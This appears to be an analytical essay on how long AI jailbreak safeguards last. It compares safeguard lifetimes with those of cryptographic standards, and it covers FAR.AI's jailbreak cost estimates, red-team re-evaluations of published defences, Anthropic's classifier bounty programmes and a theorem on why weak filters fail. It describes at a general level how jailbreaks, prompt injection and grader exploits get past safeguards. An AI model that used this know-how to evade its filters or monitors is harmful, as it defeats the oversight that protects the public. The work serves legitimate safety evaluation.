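The floor also applies only to an attacker who picks at random from this one collection of techniques. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them on every model and request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues write that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, against which fixed combinations stop working. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A different method might therefore break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6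 Sol for much less than $14,200. It is equally possible that nobody can break them at any price, and FAR.AI's results are consistent with either possibility.

An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. Someone who wants the answer to one question only has to get that question past the safeguards, and FAR.AI did not estimate what that would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which seems right.

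Even at face value, $14,200 is a modest sum. When Blaze and colleagues listed possible attackers on DES in 1996, they assigned a small business a budget of $10,000.

### If the price fell as fast as the price of AI

Suppose that $14,200 really is the price of a universal jailbreak today and that it falls as quickly as the price of AI in general. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests, at different dates. The tests covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price of a fixed score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Applied to the search for a jailbreak, that gives:

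price after *t* years = $14,200 ÷ 13<sup>*t*</sup>

The price would be about $1,090 after one year and $84 after two, and a few weeks later it would reach the $58 that FAR.AI reported for Grok. It would halve every 3.2 months, compared with the 18 months that cryptographers assumed for DES. At these rates, the price would fall as much in one year as the price of breaking DES would in five and a half.

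| Assumed rate | Halving time | Price after one year | Price after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 3.2 months | $1,090 | $84 |
| 4.7-fold a year | 5.4 months | $3,020 | $640 |
| DES era | 18 months | $8,950 | $5,640 |
| AI chips alone | 20 months | $9,530 | $6,400 |

If the cost of a jailbreak fell at the DES-era rate, a developer who wanted it to be $14,200 five years from now would need to start with a safeguard that cost $143,000 to break. If it fell 13-fold a year, the starting cost would need to be $5.3 billion.

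The 4.7-fold rate also comes from Roodman and Bye, who found that the price of a level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. The 13-fold figure is a reasonable middle estimate, but the range is very wide.

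Better chips explain little of the fall in the cost of jailbreaks. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, slightly slower than the rate cryptographers assumed for DES. If hardware were the only factor, the cost of a jailbreak would fall no faster than the cost of breaking a DES key did.

Better searching could matter much more. In FAR.AI's tests, having an expert choose the combinations raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. An AI system that chose as well as the expert could give people with no experience the same gain, which would be at least as large as the one Wiener's engineering produced for DES.

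### Why the projection may fail

The 13-fold rate applies to customers who keep switching to cheaper models. A student can use any model that solves a mathematics problem, but somebody who wants to break Claude Fable 5 has to send requests to that model and pay what Anthropic charges. Anthropic could hold that price steady for years or raise it, though its honest customers would pay it too. Only the attacker's other expenses, such as running a separate model to write and check the attempts, would fall with the general price of AI.

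A developer can also update a safeguard during the search and make weeks of an attacker's work useless, whereas the DES volunteers never had to retry a key they had ruled out. Updates do not always help. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model had a comparable number or more. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested result from more than a year of repeated improvement.

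Developers can also close an account long before the search is finished if they notice many harmful requests from one customer. With eight trial requests for each combination, the 330 tries implied by the rule of three come to more than 2,600 harmful requests. When FAR.AI sent its requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, Anthropic's systems blocked every one before the model began to answer. FAR.AI's formula leaves out the cost of lost accounts, so its prices may be too low for attackers who have to keep opening new ones. The size of any shortfall depends on how easily attackers can open new accounts, which FAR.AI did not measure.

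These obstacles protect a particular model, but an attacker usually wants a capability and will take it from any model that has it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of developing a system with a given capability has fallen quickly, which makes it harder to ensure that every such system has good safeguards. The price of getting dangerous help could therefore fall steeply even if nobody broke Claude Fable 5's safeguards. DES users did not have this problem, because anyone who wanted to read a bank's messages had to break the cipher that the bank used.

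### Differences that better measurement would not remove

Adding one bit to the DES key would have doubled the work of trying every key, but AI developers have no equivalent adjustment. They can make a classifier stricter, but it will then usually block more legitimate requests, and nobody can calculate in advance how much harder it will be to get past.

Every DES key also took the same effort to find, on average, whereas the effort needed to attack a machine learning system varies greatly from one target to the next. In one attack that Evans described, fooling an image classifier took 82 steps for an average picture but fewer than four for the 20 easiest. An attacker who can choose among many targets will need much less effort than the average.

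The cost of exhaustive key search was an upper limit on the cost of breaking DES. Nobody proved that a cheaper attack was impossible, but no practical shortcut was known, so the limit was a good estimate of the real cost. FAR.AI's $14,200 is a minimum for one method, with no known maximum and no long record of failed alternatives. A single new idea could reduce the cost of an attack to almost nothing overnight. Once a universal jailbreak is published, others can also reuse it at very little cost until the developer blocks it, whereas finding one bank's DES key did not help anyone find another's.

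Developers of hosted AI models, however, have the advantage of seeing most attacks. An attacker has to make nearly every attempt on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch, learn from the attempts and intervene. Someone attacking DES could search for a key in private for as long as necessary. Developers of open-weight models give up this advantage, since attackers can work unobserved on their own copies, without paying the developer or risking the loss of an account.

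## How long ciphers and published machine-learning defences have lasted

The price of a jailbreak in 2026 is a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last, so it makes sense to look at how long similar techniques have lasted. DES took twenty years to break, but it is a single cipher and may have been an exception. Most published machine-learning defences that specialists have re-examined failed within two years of publication, and some failed before their designers had presented them at a conference.

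### Four cryptographic standards

AES, MD5 and SHA-1 are useful comparisons because, like DES, they were adopted worldwide. AES is a cipher, while MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A software company can publish a program's fingerprint so that customers can check their download, but this is safe only if nobody can produce two different files with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and the first one counts here as the break.

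| Technique | Published | First practical break in public | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | January 1977 | June 1997 | 20 years 5 months |
| MD5 | April 1992 | August 2004 | 12 years 4 months |
| SHA-1 | April 1995 | February 2017 | 21 years 10 months |
| AES | November 2001 | None | 25 years so far |

The lifetimes of DES, SHA-1 and AES are counted from when the US government issued or approved the standard, and that of MD5 from when its designer, Ronald Rivest, published the final specification. A lifetime ends when somebody demonstrates a break that others can check. For DES that was the volunteers' key search. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented MD5 collisions at a conference in 2004, and researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017. AES has no end date. Cryptography Engineering (2026), the blog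 of the cryptographer Matthew Green, notes that the full cipher has withstood every serious attack so far, including a good deal of secret testing by the NSA.

Users of MD5 and SHA-1 had years of warning. Hans Dobbertin found a flaw in part of MD5 in 1996, eight years before the first full collision. In 2005 Wang's group described an attack on SHA-1 that needed less computation than finding a collision should take, though still too much to carry out. By cryptographers' strict standard, SHA-1 therefore lasted just under ten years. Its users had another twelve years to replace it before anyone produced a collision.

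Twenty years looks like an ordinary lifespan for these four techniques, but all four became standards, and most designs never do. For example, NIST is running a competition for new digital signature schemes, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST received 50 schemes in June 2023 and accepted 40 for the first round. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the nine that remained in May 2026. Not every scheme that dropped out was insecure, since NIST also considers speed and size, but serious breaks happen late in these competitions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, which turned out to be completely breakable in an hour on a laptop after experts had been able to study it for more than four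 years.

DES is typical of ciphers that have passed public review and become standards, but not of new designs. AI safeguards are more like the new designs, because no public competition gives outsiders years to attack a classifier before anyone relies on it.

### Three re-evaluations of machine-learning defences

The closest thing to such a review is a series of studies in which specialists tried to break published defences. The first two date from before chatbots became popular and dealt with defences meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples.

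In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences accepted for that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the thirteen papers that proposed a defence, they tested the nine whose designers claimed protection against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Six of the nine defences failed completely and one failed partly. Under attack, five of these seven classifiers labelled no more than 5 per cent of pictures correctly. The one that failed partly labelled 55 per cent correctly, on the easy task of reading handwritten digits. The conference had put its submissions online in late October 2017, and the re-evaluation appeared at the beginning of February 2018, three months before the conference met.

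Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke them all. Most added no protection. None of the thirteen was much more than two years old, and five came from a conference that had not yet taken place. The designers had tested their work more carefully than those of 2018, and for all but three defences they had tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, but these attacks were too weak. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected defences to have "undeniably" improved, but they were failing for the same reasons as before.

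The third study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), deals with language models and is much more relevant to current safeguards. It tested twelve defences, six from 2024 and six from 2025. The researchers' attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the designers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent in its designers' tests to 96 per cent. The most resistant, a detector called PIGuard, failed against 71 per cent of attacks. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 participants, between them, succeeded in every scenario they tried.

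| Study | Sample | Time from publication to break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 (history) | 9 image defences from one conference | About 3 months for most | 6 broken completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 (history) | 13 image defences from three conferences | Up to about 2 years | All 13 broken at least partly |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 language-model defences | About 3 to 22 months | Over 90% success against most, 71% against the most resistant |

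Only two of the twelve defences in the 2025 study were tested against jailbreaks, and the best attacks on them succeeded 98 and 100 per cent of the time. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's interests. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are similar problems, but two defences are a small sample for judging how well safeguards resist jailbreaks.

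Nasr and colleagues also gave themselves large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work it would take to break. Their success rates therefore can't be converted into prices like FAR.AI's. But they argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on ordinary hardware.

### Why these lifetimes are hard to interpret

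A defence with a lifetime of three months or two years had usually not resisted attack for that long. Four researchers broke the thirteen defences of the 2020 study in two months, or about one every four or five days. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence against adversarial examples worked. A defence that stood for 18 months and then fell in a week had probably gone 18 months without a competent attack. If the researchers had started a year later, its lifetime would have been a year longer, but the defence would have been no stronger.

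The same problem makes untested defences look durable. Carlini counted several hundred papers proposing defences by 2019, but the three re-evaluations together cover only 34 defences. Many of the rest have no published break, which is weak evidence of durability if nobody capable has tried to break them. Cryptographers, by contrast, worked on DES for the whole twenty years.

Other selection effects make the record look worse than it should. Researchers who want to publish a break have good reason to pick weak-looking defences, and failed attacks are hard to publish. The two later studies broke all 25 of their targets. If those targets were a random sample, the rule of three would imply that fewer than about 12 per cent of published defences can survive such an attack. The sample wasn't random, so the true share could be higher.

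The true survival rate of published defences is unlikely to be much higher than these studies found. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at their conference that was in scope, so they could not pick easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, including one they expected to hold because its evaluation was so careful.

Academic publishing is part of the explanation. Carlini points out that someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, since breaking it would leave them with nothing to publish. Each of the main conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers at the time, and there were too few expert reviewers, so a few weak papers were bound to get through. An AI company has a stronger reason to find the weaknesses in its classifier first, because it may face a scandal if the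 classifier fails.

A research prototype also usually stays as its designers published it, so one successful attack breaks it permanently, whereas the developer of a hosted model can repair it and keep it running. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that developers often patch their models as soon as somebody reports a new attack. These patches help users but make lifetimes harder to measure. Developers often don't announce them, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attack stopped working because the model became more robust or because the developer blocked that particular attack.

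Maintained products thus probably hold up better than the record of prototypes suggests, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Attacks on Model Armor, a commercial Google product and one of the twelve defences in the 2025 study, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

### The comparison with cryptography before Shannon

Carlini's remark that machine learning resembles cryptography before Shannon offers a deeper explanation. Early cipher designers generally called a cipher secure if they could not think of a way to break it. Shannon's theory let cryptographers state exactly what a cipher should achieve and what an attacker was allowed to do.

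Work on adversarial examples had rules for what counted as a successful attack. Typically, the attacker could change each pixel by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and the attack succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no equivalent rules, because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type. They describe even the pixel problem as largely unsolved after a decade, and warn that another decade of work on language models may achieve little.

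Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Cryptographers trust it because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and an AI safeguard could in principle accumulate the same kind of evidence. One difference is that cryptographers have an agreed way to describe how far each attack got, so even a failed attempt adds to the evidence.

One kind of machine-learning defence, adversarial training, did survive. Developers train a model on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. The strongest version in the 2018 re-evaluation still labelled 47 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, and in a talk about their study Athalye and colleagues said they had not been able to break it at all. Its designers had claimed only partial protection, and their claim was accurate.

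In Carlini's comparison, though, 47 per cent is a security margin of about one bit. Adversarial training was also hard to apply to large, varied collections of pictures, and it gave limited protection against kinds of change that the model had not trained on. Carlini showed in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the best accuracy under attack on a standard set of pictures rose steadily until 2020 but then levelled off, although researchers had written nearly 10,000 papers on the problem. If the trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90 per cent by 2024.

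Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the label. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said the result that had surprised him most was the success of this approach on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of pictures. Such a guarantee still holds as attackers improve, but it covers only changes below the stated size. A similar guarantee against jailbreaks would need the definitions that Rando and colleagues say are missing.

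For language models, Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of known attacks gave essentially no protection against new ones. They think such training worked for image models because it generated new attacks throughout, so the model kept facing the hardest cases anyone could find. This suggests that developers can build defences that last longer than the average prototype if they are willing to test them much more rigorously and accept partial protection.

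### HAWK and the speed of review

All these lifetimes date from a period when people did most of the searching for weaknesses. AI can now do much of that searching, and the clearest example is in cryptography.

HAWK was one of the nine signature schemes left in NIST's competition in May 2026. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of today's signature schemes. Anthropic says that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. It had been open to attack for nearly three years, counting from July 2023, when NIST accepted the first-round candidates. An Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography then had the company's Claude Mythos Preview model work on it. The model found and checked an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000.

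"Halved" means that HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended. For HAWK-256, a small version for testing, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts the security of the larger HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, down from a target of 128, and says the true figure could be as low as 81. Even the smaller loss of 20 bits cuts the work of an attack by a factor of about a million. At the pace of Moore's law, falling computer prices would have taken 30 years to make an attack that much easier.

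HAWK-512 was still far too strong to break in practice. But its main attraction was efficiency, which longer keys would have ruined, and NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its designers. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, they withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public.

The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Green writes on Cryptography Engineering that it extended well-known tools, which somebody had finally applied thoroughly enough. Any expert in the field could in principle have found it, but none did in nearly three years of review. The value of a year of review depends on how many skilled hours people put into it, and AI makes those hours much easier to buy. A design that might have stood for a decade because few people had time to study it may now last only until somebody spends $100,000 on studying it.

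HAWK was one of several such cases. The Hacker News (2026) reports on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that university researchers and Anthropic released in July 2026. Each of the five models tested broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes and six to twelve full-strength ones.

Well-studied ciphers have held up much better. Claude Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 rounds instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack would still take about 2<sup>89</sup> operations and an impossible amount of data, and it does not work on the full cipher. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger is perhaps more significant. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reported similar progress against a weakened version of another cipher, but no weakness in the full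 version.

The newest standards designed to resist quantum computers have also survived so far. An unreleased Claude model found an attack on two of them, but the attack would need a quantum computer and more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Three papers that Anthropic released at the same time contained results supporting the security of this family of schemes, so AI can also give people better grounds for trusting a design.

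AI agents now also find weaknesses in AI safeguards. Few safeguards have had anything like AES's decades of study, so in this respect they are closer to HAWK. Checking the results is also unlikely to slow attackers much, because somebody attacking a chatbot can see within seconds whether it has refused. Nobody could run the AES attack, so two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

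## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

One family of classifiers has had more public scrutiny than most AI safeguards, because Anthropic has published results for four successive designs and about 1.7 million attempts to break them. Attackers found universal jailbreaks for at least three of the four designs. Anthropic has replaced the technique each time but kept the name, so the family is nearly two years old even though the current classifiers work quite differently from the first.

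### From written rules to a block

A classifier of this kind starts as a list of rules in ordinary English, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call a constitution. It names the kinds of content to allow and to block. Their rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier would block too many harmless questions.

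Next, a language model without refusal training writes many requests and answers for every category on the list. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add harmless requests written by contractors. Because all of this text is synthetic or commissioned, the developers don't have to wait for examples from real criminals, and they can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more text.

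The developers then train a language model on the labelled examples. The first version used two such models, one for the user's request and one for the answer. The second computes a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score is an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, judging by the text so far. The system stops the answer at the first token *k* where

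P(harmful | first *k* tokens) > threshold

so it can cut off a reply in the middle of a sentence.

To choose thresholds for the two classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals on a collection of ordinary conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point. The classifiers therefore provided as much security as the limits on refusing honest users allowed.

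At release, the rules, the classifier's parameters and the threshold are fixed and are the same for every user. The developer of a hosted model can later change the threshold by editing a number. To recognise something new, the classifier must be retrained with new examples, but the model it screens can stay unchanged.

Developers use this freedom both to tighten safeguards and to loosen them. Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) says the classifier blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99 per cent of cases. A month later Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85 per cent because too many of them had stopped harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still refused dual-use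 work such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI had tested Claude Fable 5 in June and July, so its result for biology describes a stricter safeguard than the one in use by mid-August, a problem that tests of DES did not have.

### Two months without a break, then five days

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them actively took part over two months. They had to find a single method of getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The top reward was $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they report "over 3,000" hours.

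None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but Sharma and colleagues think many of these successes deserved lower scores. Participants had learned to exploit the automated grading, which rewarded long technical answers even when they included little that would help anyone build a weapon.

This result is less impressive because the prototype was unusable. It refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, and a filter that strict will block many attacks. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

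In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get past its classifiers in a week-long demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

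This version lasted less than a week, timed in the same way as DES, from release to the first public break. The comparison is unfair in some respects because the test favored attackers. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have retrained them and investigated the people who kept triggering them.

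The number of days also depends on how many people are trying. At 1,800 working hours a year, 3,700 hours is about two years of work for one person. The prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 that Anthropic announced on the third day may also have helped.

The prototype also had a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. As a result, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The error had nothing to do with classification, and Smid and Branstad had made a similar point about systems protected by DES.

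### Four designs in a year

Anthropic kept attacking its own system and found that checking requests and answers separately could miss answers that look harmless alone but are plainly harmful when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three replacements for this design.

The first replacement is an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. It was more robust but cost 50 per cent more to run. The next design, a two-stage cascade, saves money by having a small classifier screen everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. A flag from the small classifier only triggers a second check, so its developers could make it oversensitive.

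The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies the guarded model's own activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has to compute these activations anyway in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

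final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all exchanges, or 500 in a million.

Anthropic paid people to attack all four designs, including its rebuilt version of the original. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

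| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

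The clearest improvement is the fall in cost, which makes the classifiers much more likely to stay switched on. The original classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running a model, and Anthropic puts the figure for the newest design at about 1 per cent.

The gain in robustness is less certain. One success in 53,000 attempts corresponds to 15.7 bits and one in 198,000 to 17.6, so the margin apparently grew by nearly two bits in about a year, whereas DES lost two-thirds of a bit a year as computers got cheaper. But the 17.6-bit figure is based on a single vulnerability. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce three or four, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate, which is better evidence that the newer approach helps but doesn't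 establish which of the three is strongest. These bits also aren't comparable with those for FAR.AI's random combinations, because people who attack a system by hand learn from each attempt.

Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 per cent figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The newest design refuses about a third less than the rebuilt original, which refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic, but slightly more than the two designs in between.

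### How long an attack took

Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the successful attackers said they had worked. The four universal jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, but that figure is for high-risk vulnerabilities, which require getting answers to only six of the eight questions. The single high-risk vulnerability in the newest design took 30 hours. Because the 100-hour and 33-hour figures measure different achievements, the drop doesn't mean that the cascade was three times easier to break.

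All four figures also leave out the work of everyone who failed. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest design and found one high-risk vulnerability. At $200 an hour, the successful attacker's 30 hours would cost $6,000, while the whole effort would cost about $347,000. Someone planning an attack can't know that they will succeed as quickly, so they should expect to pay closer to the larger figure, at least if they are no more skilled than the average participant.

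Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme had made 569,000 attempts on the same design without finding one. The newest design's own programme has also produced no known universal jailbreak, but it received only about a third as many attempts. The bounty results are useful for comparing designs, but they are weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

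Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on the original design, using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent correctly, compared with 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under the other. Counting jailbreaks does not measure this benefit of the safeguard, but the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

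### One name, several techniques

DES stayed the same until its withdrawal, but the technique behind Constitutional Classifiers has changed while the name has not. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* applies the label "production-grade" to the two-stage cascade, whereas the January 2026 text of the same paper applies it to the later design with the probe. A customer who reads that a model has Constitutional Classifiers therefore learns very little about which technique is protecting it.

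Whether a retrained classifier is a new technique or the old one with a new key is hard to say in general, but fairly clear here. Training the same design on extra examples is something like changing the key, while moving from separate checks to an exchange classifier, and then to a probe, changes the technique. By this count, Anthropic went through four techniques, in about the time a standards body needs to discuss a single one.

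Each version can be short-lived while the programme lasts a long time. What matters to the public is then the share of time for which the current version is broken:

share of time exposed = repair time ÷ (time to break + repair time)

DES held for 245 months and stayed in force for another 95 after it was publicly broken, leaving it exposed for 28 per cent of its official life. A classifier that held for five days at a time and took its developer one day to repair after each break would be exposed for 17 per cent of the time. That is a smaller share than for DES, despite a lifetime roughly 1,500 times shorter.

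The calculation depends on the developer finding out about each break. People publicized the DES keys they found, but someone who finds a jailbreak in order to build a weapon will keep it secret. Repairs can also be slow even when the problem is well known, as with the jailbreak that worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. Even a day of exposure may be enough, because a dangerous answer stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the classifier that let it through.

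### Guardrails that keep learning

If repair time matters this much, automating the repairs is an obvious step. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has done so for the classifier it sells to customers such as banks. Companies often call such a product a guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system has worked since April 2026.

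Software monitors the traffic the classifier has screened and looks for two kinds of failure: familiar harmful requests disguised in new ways, and kinds of harmful content the classifier was not trained on. A staff member confirms that the threat is real. One AI agent then writes about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. A second checks them and keeps mainly those that the current classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence. A third oversees the training of a new classifier on these examples and those kept from earlier rounds, then tests the result. The new version is deployed only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any old one.

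The score is F<sub>1</sub>, which falls both when a classifier misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones:

F<sub>1</sub> = 100 × 2*TP* ÷ (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of harmful requests the classifier caught, *FP* is the number of harmless ones it blocked, and *FN* is the number of harmful ones it missed. A perfect classifier scores 100.

Ming and colleagues followed six threats through six updates. Before any update, the classifier scored 22 to 84 on these threats. Each update raised the score on the threat it targeted to between 97 and 99, and all six scores were still at least 96 at the end. Performance on general safety tests stayed about the same. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack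 in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

Handling 15 threats in two months, one after another, would leave a known gap open for about 16 to 25 per cent of the time if each took 16 to 24 hours, and 41 to 92 per cent if each took 40 to 90 hours. In practice the staff had managed only three or four threats a month, so 15 would have taken them four or five months. These figures count time only from when somebody confirms a threat. How long attackers had been using it before then is unknown.

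However, each update did little against threats the classifier had not yet seen. Ming and colleagues report that its score on the sixth threat began at 58 and had reached only 69 after five updates aimed at other threats. The update aimed at the sixth threat raised it to 97. Nasr and colleagues found much the same with language models trained on known attacks. Sangfor's system is therefore a very fast way of patching, and it fits the software pattern of endless repairs.

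Another reason for caution is that Sangfor chose the six threats and built the main tests from its own traffic, although the classifier also did well on three sets of attacks reproduced from academic papers. Nobody has reported attacking the updated versions with knowledge of how they learn. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, while many attackers work through a long conversation. A classifier that learns from live traffic could also learn from traffic an attacker has planted. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation partly for this reason, so the process will never be fully automatic.

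### The theorem about weak filters

A group of cryptographers and computer scientists has proved that, under certain assumptions, there is no guarantee that a classifier can learn to recognise every kind of attack, so patching may never end. The group includes Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for her work in cryptography.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2026) considers a filter that inspects requests before they reach a language model. It proves that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there is a model and a way of writing harmful requests to it so that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish them from the harmless ones. The result holds for any definition of "harmful".

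The proof assumes that the filter uses much less computing than the model. The filter's developers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't access the model's parameters when it runs. It must also let nearly all harmless requests through, since otherwise it could block everything. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that can be set quickly but take a long, predictable amount of computing to solve, which adding more computers doesn't speed up. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers have several plausible candidates.

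Almost every filter in commercial use meets the condition about computing. Ball and colleagues point out that the largest model in Meta's Llama Guard series has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots it might have to guard. A filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive, and would need its own safeguard. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful would still use the untrusted model.

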